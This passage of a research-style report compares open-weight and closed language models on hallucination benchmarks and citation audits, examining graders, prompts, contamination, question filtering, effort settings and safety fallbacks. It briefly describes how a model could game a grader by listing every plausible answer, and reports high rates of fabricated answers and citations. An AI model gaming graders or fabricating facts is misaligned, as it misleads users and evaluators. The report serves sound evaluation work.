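| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Cleaning up the answer key raised the same model's score by more than four points. Almost two of those points came from accepting ranges for numerical answers. For example, OpenAI's original grader would reject 8,333 as the number of UN volunteers serving in 2019 because the key listed 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

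Removing questions because of publishers' restrictions could favor Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all sell mainly closed models. These restrictions are the controls the three companies offer publishers for keeping pages away from their models. If the companies respect the controls, their models miss facts that another developer's crawler may have picked up, and removing the questions hides this gap. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 0.6 points from the removal, so the advantage was small, at least for Google.

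### How the prompt changes the result

The same thousand questions can measure quite different things depending on the text added after them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, used to ask the questions with nothing added, according to its *SimpleQA Verified*. With no added text, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

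Epoch reports accuracy, so the two Claude models' caution counted against them. Haas and colleagues' results show how misleading this can be. Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% of all the questions right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 27.8%, which makes Gemini look more knowledgeable. But Claude answered only 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, while Gemini answered nearly all of them and got 28.7% of those right. Claude would have matched Gemini's overall accuracy by guessing correctly on about 13% of the questions it declined, but these scores don't show whether it could have.

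On August 27, 2026, Epoch began instructing models to guess. The instruction starts "This is a guessing game, not a test", says that wrong answers carry no penalty, and asks for a single best guess. Epoch and its partner Generality Labs chose this wording after trying nine versions and the bare question on 12 models. Across the models Epoch re-evaluated, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch withdrew its older scores.

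Epoch's scores since then measure knowledge. Models decline almost no questions, so the hallucination rate is close to 100% for all of them and can't be used to compare them. A model that would normally decline questions it can't answer gets the same score as one that would normally make up an answer, if both can answer the same questions correctly. This is the fairer way to measure what a model knows, but the scores are not evidence about fabrication.

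AA-Omniscience's prompt pushes in the other direction by reminding the model to admit ignorance, which most users never do. A model that declines readily when reminded but guesses otherwise will therefore have a lower hallucination rate on this test than in an ordinary chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 evidently declines without a reminder. An open-weight model with a low rate is worth retesting without the reminder before anyone relies on it.

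### Questions chosen to defeat particular models

If a test's makers keep the questions that a certain model gets wrong, that model will score worse than an equally good one that they did not use for this. Some of the questions they keep are ones the first model missed by bad luck. Related models may also score worse, since they often share training data and therefore have the same gaps in knowledge.

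Haas and colleagues used three closed models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to filter the questions. When several questions shared a source or looked alike, they preferred to keep one that all three models had missed. At the end they discarded questions that all three had answered correctly. They graded both versions of the test with the same grader, so the results before and after can be compared.

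| Model | F-score on SimpleQA | F-score on SimpleQA Verified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 | −4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 | −4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 55.6 | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 31.9 | 33.3 | +1.4 |

GPT-4o was one of the filter models, and the two Claude models are successors of another. All three did significantly worse on the new test, but DeepSeek R1, the only open-weight model in the comparison, did not. It was level with Claude Opus 4 on the old questions and five points ahead on the new ones. The filter may not explain all of this, since the mix of topics also changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not do significantly worse even though an older Gemini was in the filter. Still, SimpleQA Verified probably makes open-weight models look slightly better than they should in comparisons with GPT-4o or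 Claude models of that period.

The memory test in the FACTS suite has the opposite bias. Cheng and colleagues filtered questions with open-weight models because they planned to rank closed models and wanted to treat them equally. This works for their own table, which contains only closed models. But anyone who adds an open-weight model to the table is testing it on questions that five other open-weight models have already failed.

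That test also depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used a search tool to produce the provisional answers and also grades the replies. Three people checked the provisional answers. Cheng and colleagues got the same ranking with a panel of graders from three companies, so the grading seems unlikely to favor Gemini. They could not use the panel to test whether the choice of questions does.

Because of this kind of bias, Artificial Analysis advises against directly comparing GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 models with other models on Humanity's Last Exam. The makers of that test, a set of very hard academic questions, used those models to select the questions. The same caution should apply to whichever models filtered AA-Omniscience in 2025. If they came mostly from closed labs, the original test was a little too hard on those labs' 2025 models, though the effect on their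 successors has probably faded by now.

### Contamination

A model that has seen a test question and its answer in training can repeat the answer without knowing much else about the subject. This contamination raises accuracy and also lowers the share of wrong answers, because the model has fewer questions left to get wrong. Learning a fact from an underlying source, such as a law textbook, is not contamination, because the test is meant to measure that knowledge.

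SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since 2024, and the Verified set is public too. Epoch suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is contaminated on the Verified set. A suspicion about one model is weak evidence about a whole group, and this model is closed, since Alibaba did not release its weights. Publishing a model's weights after training does not affect contamination, which depends on what text the developer collects and how carefully it filters that text.

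Keeping questions private is the usual defense. Half of the FACTS memory questions are private, and Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of the questions in the original AA-Omniscience. For version 1.1, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991. On average, the public score was 0.2 points lower than the private score.

This is reassuring about how the company divided the questions, but it is weaker evidence against contamination than it seems. The public questions in version 1.1 are not the ones the company published earlier, so the 86 models had little or no chance to train on them. The comparison does provide a baseline for later models. If a model released in 2027 scores ten points higher on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination will be the obvious explanation. A very high correlation across 86 models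 could also hide one or two contaminated models, so the gap between each model's public and private scores matters more than the overall correlation.

Private questions are also harder to keep private when the model is closed, because the evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers. *The Batch*, a newsletter, reports in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that Anthropic required users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on those terms. There is no sign that Anthropic trained on anyone's test, but that risk exists only with models that evaluators cannot run themselves.

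### Graders

Grading a reply against an answer key is mostly mechanical. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies to SimpleQA and disagreed with the grader on two. The hard cases are a small number of replies that do not fit the grading categories. To find them, Haas and colleagues had the grader mark each reply ten times and looked at those where its verdicts varied most. One question was how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The answer in the key is 200, and a model replied that she could do three a minute, or 180 an hour. Other replies claimed that the information did not exist, or discussed the topic without giving a number.

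Haas and colleagues rewrote the grading rules for replies that list several candidate answers. If the model doesn't settle on one, the grader treats the question as declined. Without this rule, a model could raise its score by naming every plausible answer.

When graders err, they tend to be too strict. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes between matching the reference answer and being true. Compared with human judgments of truth, labels based on strict matching erred mainly by marking true answers as hallucinations. Strict grading therefore overstates fabrication, especially for models that phrase answers differently from the reference or give more detail. Neither trait has an obvious connection with whether a model's weights are public.

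AA-Omniscience has had three graders in its first year. Gemini 3 Flash Preview replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash after Google retired the older model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna took over on August 6. In announcing the latest change, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, which averages many tests. But AA-Omniscience made up only 12% of that index at the time, so a model's accuracy could rise by eight points and its hallucination rate fall by eight, and the index would rise by only one.

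Claude Fable 5's scores give a better idea of the effect. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of 40 for it. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, or a net score of about 43. The test still used the version 1 questions, so the new grader is the most likely cause of the difference, though the company may also have rerun the model under different settings. A three-point difference would be enough to reorder closely matched models. The company updated its whole leaderboard in August, so the risk is in comparing scores from articles published before and after the update. For example, in July Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for the Chinese model Kimi K3, using the previous grader.

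### Effort settings and fallback models

The same model can be tested at different effort settings, which can change its score. Claude Fable 5.2's net scores at three settings in December 2026 were close, at 67, 65 and 64. The gap can be much wider between the highest and lowest settings, and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 11 times as much text at its highest setting as at its lowest over the whole Intelligence Index. Headlines usually report the result from the highest setting. Comparing a closed model's best result with an open-weight model's default result favors the closed model on accuracy, but the effect on guessing varies by model.

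The Fable 5.2 entries also carry the label "Default Fallback". Anthropic screens prompts to its most capable models for dangerous subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and it can pass flagged prompts to an older model. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 in June, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions in its place, so the published score combines results from both models. Many of the questions passed to Opus 4.8 were presumably harmless science questions, since the test has no dangerous ones in that field.

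The blended score is right for customers who enable the fallback, since they receive those answers, but it is the wrong measure of Fable 5's own abilities. Leaving out the fallback can measure those abilities even less accurately. Vals AI, another evaluation company, published scores both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% with the fallback and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure, dropping it from second place to 94th.

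Counting refusals as failures lowers a model's accuracy but improves its hallucination rate. Fable 5's September figures were about 65 right and 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Suppose the fallback model supplied nine of the 100 responses, with half of them right and a quarter wrong. If those nine had been refusals, the grader would have recorded them as declined, and the hallucination rate would have fallen from 64% to about 51%. The drop would have come from a filter, not from the model recognizing its limits. An open-weight model run on the evaluator's own computers has no such filter.

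### One set of weights, several scores

A problem specific to open-weight models is that many companies rent out the same model, and some run it worse than others. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) highlighted surprisingly large differences between hosts of gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics exam. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index to track such differences. The company runs the official weights on its own hardware, following the developer's advice, and reports each host's score as a percentage of the score from its own run.

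The worst hosts of GLM-5.2 scored half the reference or less on 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, because they limited output length and cut the model off while it was still reasoning. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test of using software tools, compared with 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists other causes of low scores, including quantization (storing the weights with less precision to save memory and money).

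A bad host makes an open-weight model look less accurate than it is, but may well also make it seem to fabricate less than it does. AA-Omniscience's grading rules count an empty reply as declining to answer. If a host had cut off a random tenth of GLM-5.2's replies before any answer appeared, the model's accuracy would have dropped from 25% to about 23%, and its hallucination rate from 28% to about 24%. The index does not include AA-Omniscience, so how often this happens is unknown. Cut-offs should be rarer than on Humanity's Last Exam, because short factual questions need less reasoning.

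Occasionally, a model listed as "open" was still closed when it was tested. Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3 in July through the service of its developer, Moonshot AI, which had announced plans to publish the weights but had not yet published them. The score therefore reflects performance on Moonshot's servers, and someone who rents the model elsewhere may get worse results.

### A checklist for comparing an open and a closed model

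Epoch AI warns in *why benchmarking is hard* that differences in setup and access make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. The checks below address the differences that matter most here.

1. Use the same version of the test and the same grader for both models. For AA-Omniscience, do not mix scores from before and after August 6, 2026, or from versions 1 and 1.1.
2. Give both models the same prompt, and say whether it invites them to guess or to decline.
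3. Find out which models the test's makers used to select hard questions. Expect those models and their close relatives to score a little too low.
4. Prefer private questions. If there is a public set as well, look at each model's gap between the two.
5. State the reasoning effort, and compare best with best or settings of similar cost.
6. For the closed model, ask how many questions a filter blocked or a fallback model answered, and how the evaluator counted them.
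7. For the open-weight model, name the host or run the official weights, and check for empty and cut-off replies before counting them as declined.
8. Publish the number of right, partly right, wrong and declined answers for each model, along with the date.

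## Do open models fabricate more than closed ones?

The best closed models answered more factual questions correctly than the best open-weight ones when AA-Omniscience came out in November 2025, and they still did in December 2026. Neither group consistently guesses less, though. Some open models guess much less than well-known closed ones and others guess more, so a headline comparing the two groups can favor either one, depending on which models and which measure its writer picks.

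### November 2025

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch. Only three, all closed, gave more right answers than wrong ones, and their margins were thin. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, and got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. Grok 4 tied with GPT-5 for the highest accuracy, 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 64% of the questions it didn't get right, so it had almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

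No open-weight model scored above zero on AA-Omniscience, but Llama 3.1 405B did better than its age would suggest. Meta released it in 2024, and most general benchmarks place it well below newer models. On AA-Omniscience, it beat the closed Grok 4 Fast and Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2 models, which have a trillion parameters to Llama's 405 billion. Jackson and colleagues reported at the benchmark's launch that Llama had one of the lowest hallucination rates of any model tested, 51%, close to Claude 4.1 Opus's 48%.

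Llama can have answered at most about a third of the questions correctly, given its 51% hallucination rate and negative net score. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 had the highest accuracy among the open models, but Kimi K2 Thinking still finished behind Llama because it guessed more.

Other pairs from the same month show the opposite. The closed Claude 4.5 Haiku and the open gpt-oss-120b had similar accuracy, but Haiku guessed far less. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates on the list, though other closed models had much higher rates. GPT-5's was 81%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times Haiku's.

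### January to July 2026

Expectations were still low in January, when Artificial Analysis (2026) credited Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with a "low hallucination rate" of 64%. The model's net score was −11. Only five models then scored above zero, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. One of them, Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, got 54% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 88%.

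By the end of April, the leading open models had nearly caught up with the closed ones in general ability. Artificial Analysis put the best of them 3 to 6 points behind the closed leaders on its Intelligence Index. The gap was much larger on AA-Omniscience, where the best of three open models was 14 points behind the worst of three closed ones. Among the open models, Kimi K2.6 had a net score of +6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro +4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro −10. Among the closed models, GPT-5.5 had +20, Claude Opus 4.7 +26 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview +33.

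DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest of the three open models at 1.6 trillion parameters, did worst because it guessed significantly more than the other two. Kimi K2.6's score came mainly from its low hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted when the model came out.

In July, Kimi K3 raised the best score for this group to +18. Artificial Analysis attributed the improvement to higher accuracy, at 46% compared with 33% for Kimi K2.6. The closed record had also risen by then, to +40, which Claude Fable 5 reached in June. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed that score to the model's knowledge rather than to declining to answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* called the model's 55% hallucination rate "middling".

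For some of these models, the published figures include the net score and the hallucination rate but not the accuracy. The accuracy follows from the other two. If a is the accuracy in percent and h is the hallucination rate as a fraction, the model gives h(100 − a) wrong answers per 100 questions, so

net score = a − h(100 − a), and therefore a = (net score + 100h) / (1 + h).

For Claude Opus 4.7, this gives (26 + 36) / 1.36, or about 46%. The table uses the same calculation for Claude Fable 5 and MiMo V2.5 Pro. MiMo V2.5 Pro's hallucination rate of 25% was the third-lowest on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard in April. All seven results come from version 1 of the test, before the grader changed in August. Some rows are off by a point because of rounding.

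| Model | Weights | Date (2026) | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Precision | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | June | 61 | 21 | 55% | 74% | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | April | 46 | 20 | 36% | 70% | +26 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 57 | 37 | 86% | 61% | +20 |
| Kimi K3 | Open (published after the test) | July | 46 | 28 | 51% | 62% | +18 |
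| Kimi K2.6 | Open | April | 33 | 26 | 39% | 56% | +6 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Open | April | 23 | 19 | 25% | 55% | +4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June | 25 | 21 | 28% | 54% | +4 |

The precision column leaves out partly right answers, so it is slightly too high, but these answers seem rare. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That is about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, which leaves only 2 or 3 partly right ones.

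The open models gave no more wrong answers than the closed ones, with 19 to 28 per 100 questions compared with 20 to 37. But they also gave fewer right answers. MiMo V2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but Opus gave twice as many right ones.

MiMo still has the lower hallucination rate, 25% against 36% for Opus, because it missed more questions. But it gave no fewer false answers to these questions than Opus did, and only half as many correct ones.

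Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 are close on net score and precision, but GPT-5.5 gives 11 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Which is preferable depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer when a right one earns one point. A model scores the same as a program that always declines when L equals the model's right answers divided by its wrong ones. This ratio is about 1.2 for MiMo V2.5 Pro and GLM-5.2, 1.3 for Kimi K2.6, 1.5 for GPT-5.5, 1.7 for Kimi K3, 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2.9 for Claude Fable 5. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, always declining is better than using any of the four open models or GPT-5.5 on questions this hard, assuming that none of them adjusts to the penalty.

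Openness by itself can't make a model fabricate. Kimi K3 was closed when Artificial Analysis tested it in July and is open now, but publishing its weights did not change them, so a faithful copy will guess exactly as often as the original did. Any real difference between open and closed models has to come from who builds them and how.

### The current version of the test

Scores from version 1.1 belong in a separate table. The Artificial Analysis board for December 2026 lists the top three results on each measure in text and plots the rest in charts. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the top three places for both accuracy and net score, so every other model must have an accuracy of at most 77% and a net score of at most 64.

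The limit on accuracy is tighter for models that rarely guess. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has a hallucination rate of 4%, so if its accuracy is a%, its net score is a − 0.04(100 − a), or 1.04a − 4. Since the net score is no more than 64, a is at most about 65, or 66 allowing for rounding. The table gives limits like this one where the exact figure appears only on a chart.

| Model | Weights | Effort setting | Date (2026) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
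|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | Max | December | 79% | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | Xhigh | December | 78% | about 59% | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | High | December | 77% | about 57% | 64 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Max | November | up to 77% | 59% | up to 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Max | October | up to 76% | 50% | up to 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | High | October | up to 68% | 11% | up to 64 |
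| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | Medium | December | up to 66% | 4% | up to 64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | High | December | up to 66% | 4% | up to 64 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Low | Late 2026 | 42% | 77% | −2 |
| LFM3-1.7B | Open | Not given | December | Far below the leaders | 8% | Far below the leaders |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The rates for Claude Fable 5.2 are rough estimates from its accuracy and net score. It misses so few questions that rounding alone could put its rate at maximum effort anywhere from 51% to 63%, so it may guess slightly more or slightly less than GPT-6.2 Astra.

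Kimi K3's row comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* page, which lists it as an open-weight model whose license allows commercial use with some restrictions. The model gives about 44 wrong answers and 42 right ones per 100 questions, a poor result compared with its score of +18 in July. The harder questions explain some of the drop, but removing easy ones should hardly affect the hallucination rate, which rose from 51% to 77%. That rise is more likely due to the effort setting, since these figures are for Kimi K3's low setting rather than its only other one, max. The new grader and the new questions may also have contributed.

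The row therefore understates how well open models perform, especially as Moonshot has already replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But even the best open model can't have overtaken Claude Fable 5.2, because it would then appear in the top three. A closed model still has the highest accuracy and the highest net score.

### Spread within each group

In the version 1 results from April to July 2026, the open models had a lower average hallucination rate than the closed ones, 36% compared with 59%, but the two groups did not form separate clusters. The closed models ranged from 36% to 86%, and the open ones from 25% to 51%. The 23-point difference between the averages is smaller than the spread within either group, which was 50 points for the closed models and 26 for the open ones.

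That difference is shaky, too, because it leaves out two models that would shrink it and might eliminate it. One is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which guessed more than its open peers. If it had guessed on every question it missed, the open average would be 49%. The other is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which would lower the closed average. Its accuracy was no higher than GPT-5.5's 57% and its net score was +33, so its hallucination rate was at most about 56%.

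On version 1.1, the closed models range from 4% to 59% and the two open ones from 8% to 77%. With one setting per model (the higher one for Gemini 4 Carbon), the closed models average 36% and the open ones 42%, so the open models now seem to guess more. But the open average combines a tiny model that nearly always declines with a huge one running at low effort, so it isn't representative of either, and adding one more open model could easily reverse the order again.

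The company that made a model is not a good guide to its rate either. Anthropic had the three lowest rates in November 2025, but by June 2026 its flagship ranked near the middle. Google's rate fell from 88% with Gemini 3 Pro to 4% with Gemini 4 Argon in less than a year. A buyer who cares about guessing has to look up the specific model and setting, and check again when the next version comes out.

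### Why tiny models can have the lowest rates

A few of the lowest hallucination rates belong to small, little-known models. Around September 2026, when the Artificial Analysis board still used version 1, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. It is an open model with about a billion parameters. LFM3-1.7B, which had the third-lowest rate in December, is more than a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3.

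Models of this size can store few of the facts that AA-Omniscience tests, so declining is nearly always the right decision for them. Suppose LFM3-1.7B gets 9 questions in 100 right, about as many as Liquid AI's larger LFM2.5-8B-A1B did on the old version. At a rate of 8%, it would answer about 7 of the other 91 wrongly and decline or get partly right the remaining 84. It would answer about one question in six, and nearly half of its answers would be wrong.

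If Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, gets 60 right, it misses 40. At a hallucination rate of 4%, it would answer fewer than 2 of those 40 wrongly, so about 97% of the answers it gives would be true. The two models' hallucination rates are only 4 points apart, but Gemini would be a useful reference source and the other model would be close to useless without a search tool.

A low fabrication rate is also easier for the tiny model to achieve. If it declined every question, it would lose only 9 right answers per 100, while Claude Fable 5.2 would lose 79. To get a low rate without losing its right answers, a knowledgeable model has to identify the relatively few questions it will get wrong, and many of those are probably about things it half knows.

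Being small does not make a model cautious, however. LFM2.5-8B-A1B's predecessor was also small, and it guessed on nearly every question it missed.

Low fabrication rates still have some use in small models. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models that can answer few questions but decline the rest may suit systems with access to tools, because they can pass a question to a search engine instead of making up an answer. The 84 questions that LFM3-1.7B leaves unanswered in the example are a strength in such a system, provided that something else answers them.

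### Differences by subject

In November 2025, no model led in all six domains. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The overall winner was not the best model for health questions. All three domain leaders are closed, so no open model led in any domain.

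Lower-ranked models could place very differently from one subject to another. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues found similar strengths and weaknesses among other less capable models, which suggests that a mid-ranked open model may be a reasonable choice in a subject where it does well.

Small leads within a domain may be due to chance. If the original test's questions were split evenly across six domains, each domain had 1,000. The sampling error on a domain's net score would then be about 5 points either way for a model with roughly the same proportions of right and wrong answers as Claude 4.1 Opus. The three leading models were all within 5 points of each other overall, so some of their domain wins may have been luck. The error is larger in version 1.1, which has half as many questions. For one of the 42 topics,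 with about 70 questions each, it could easily be 15 points or more.

In the current board's charts, Artificial Analysis colors each domain separately, with green for the best score in that domain and red for the worst, so the colors don't show in which domain a model scores higher. A model that is green in law and yellow in health compares better with its rivals in law, but it may still get more health questions right if law is harder for every model. A similar chart for programming languages has the same limitation, though a software team would find it more useful than the overall ranking.

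A team choosing an open model for, say, tax law can't rely on the 600 public questions from the original test either, which Jackson and colleagues warn are too few for results by domain. A few hundred questions from the team's own work would be a better guide.

### Are open models less reliable?

Whether the claim holds depends on what "reliable" means. The table below gives each group's best result and average across the seven models from April to July 2026. The best results in a column can come from different models.

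| Measure | Best closed | Best open | Closed average | Open average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 61% | 46% | 55% | 32% |
| Precision (higher is better) | 74% | 62% | 68% | 57% |
| Net score (higher is better) | +40 | +18 | +29 | +8 |
| Wrong-answer share (lower is better) | 20% | 19% | 26% | 23% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 36% | 25% | 59% | 36% |

The claim that closed models are more reliable is mostly right if "reliable" means that their answers can be trusted. Closed models had higher precision on average, and the best closed model beat the best open one by 12 points. GPT-5.5 is the exception, with precision no higher than Kimi K3's. The claim also holds for accuracy and net score. It fails if "reliable" means admitting ignorance, which the open models in this table did more readily. The open models also gave slightly fewer false answers per 100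 questions.

That last result is due to GPT-5.5. Without it, the closed models' average for wrong answers falls from 26% to 20%, which is lower than the open models' average. Their average hallucination rate also falls, to 46%, but is still higher than that of the open models.

A writer who compares only one flagship from each side has even more freedom to choose the result. Comparing GPT-5.5 with MiMo V2.5 Pro makes closed models look more than three times as prone to guessing. Comparing Kimi K3 with Claude Opus 4.7 makes the open model look worse, at 51% for Kimi and 36% for Claude. Both comparisons use real numbers from the same version of the test. In April, the closed model's lead on net score was 14 points if one compared GPT-5.5 with Kimi K2.6, and 43 points if one compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

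Averaging over a whole leaderboard avoids hand-picking models, but it counts a model three times if it appears at three effort settings. Open developers also publish many small models, which lower the open group's average accuracy and can push its hallucination rate up or down. The behavior of a model with a billion parameters doesn't help someone choose between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.2.

Even a careful combination of measures can mislead. AA-Omniscience contributes 15 points out of 100 to the current Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 10 of these depend on accuracy and 5 on avoiding hallucinations. Kimi K3 at low effort earns about 4.2 points for accuracy and 1.2 for avoiding hallucinations, a total of 5.4. A program that declined every question would earn 5. LFM3-1.7B would match Kimi K3 by getting 8% of the questions right.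 The AA-Omniscience component is therefore a poor guide to which of these two models knows more, though most of the Index measures other things.

The claim also depends on the date. In April 2026, the open Kimi K2.6 had a higher net score than any of the 36 models, open or closed, in the November 2025 results, though it was only slightly ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus. Kimi K3 tripled K2.6's score in July, but it was still 15 points below the score Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached by April.

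## Does the pattern hold for citations, long answers and search?

AA-Omniscience tests one fact at a time and allows no tools. People also ask models for reading lists and long explanations, and often let them search the web. Tests of these uses give results similar to those for short questions. The best closed models usually perform best, but the results for open and closed models overlap considerably, and several of the comparisons are too uneven to show much.

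### An audit of 69,557 citations

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for scholarly papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program looked up each of the 69,557 citations in three databases (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored the best match from 0 to 100. The title counted for 60% of the score, and the authors and year for 20% each. Naser counted every citation that scored below 80 as fabricated, and also tried a looser cutoff of 65.

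| Model | Weights | Citations | Fabricated (cutoff 80) | Fabricated (cutoff 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | Closed | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Open | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
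| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Closed | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The group means were 41.3% for open models and 42.3% for closed ones, and Naser concluded that you can learn almost nothing about a model's citations from whether its weights are public. Those means pool all the citations in a group, so a model that wrote more of them counts for more. The two GPT-5 models had the lowest rates, but they count the least because they wrote the fewest citations. If every model counts equally, the closed group is ahead, with an average of 37.1% against 41.5% for open models. At the looser cutoff, the averages are 17.1% for open models and 17.2% for closed ones.

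Five open and five closed models are too few to choose between these results. Without GPT-5-mini, the closed average would rise from 37.1% to 43.6%. All five closed models also come from their developers' small, cheap tiers, while the open models include large ones such as Kimi K2.5. Naser left out the biggest closed models, such as Claude Opus, so the audit can't show whether those models fabricate fewer citations than open ones.

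The automated matching is another weakness, because a low score can mean either that a paper doesn't exist or that the model got a real paper's details wrong. About 58% of the citations Naser counted as fabricated scored between 65 and 79. GPT-4.1-mini checked 75 citations from that band using web search and classified 71 as real. Most of the "fabricated" citations were therefore probably real papers with some details wrong. At the looser cutoff, the overall fabrication rate falls from 42% to 17%, and Kimi K2.5 replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 in last place.

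Matching programs have misled researchers before. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. A later version corrected that figure after a re-audit and warns that when a program reads references from a PDF, a lost space can make a real identifier look invented. Naser's program avoided that fault because it read the models' output directly, but it still had to pick titles and names out of free text.

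### Why the rates by prompt are higher than the total

The fabrication rate was 74.1% for requests for "recent" papers and 55.0% for requests for "seminal" ones. Both are well above the overall rate of 42%, so the overall rate can't be an average of the two.

The overall rate is probably lower because it also covers prompts that gave the model a list of candidate papers and told it to pick the best five, which left little room for fabrication. Each model received 606 prompts to recall papers (101 topics, two framings, three repeats) and, judging by the total number of responses, about 606 to pick from a list. If each recall prompt produced the requested minimum of eight papers and each list prompt produced five, 8 in 13 citations came from memory. If 65% of those were fabricated and none of the rest were, the overall rate would be about 40%, close to what Naser found. The higher figures are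 therefore a better guide for someone who asks a model for a reading list.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the ranking. GPT-5-mini would have copied about 3,030 of its 3,555 citations from the lists and recalled only about 525 from memory, less than one per request. It seems to have declined most of the recall requests or answered them with very few citations. Its 11.4% may therefore reflect its copying more than its recall.

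Naser also suggests filtering out fabrications by checking whether several models give the same reference. References that three or more models gave for the same prompt were real 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for those that only one model gave. This makes sense because models are unlikely to invent the same paper independently. But every model was given candidate lists with the same titles, which probably inflated the 95.6%.

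### Other citation tests

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included larger closed models. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. They counted a reference as fabricated only if its title matched no paper in four indexes, and people reviewed every near match. The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for the small open model Ministral 3B.

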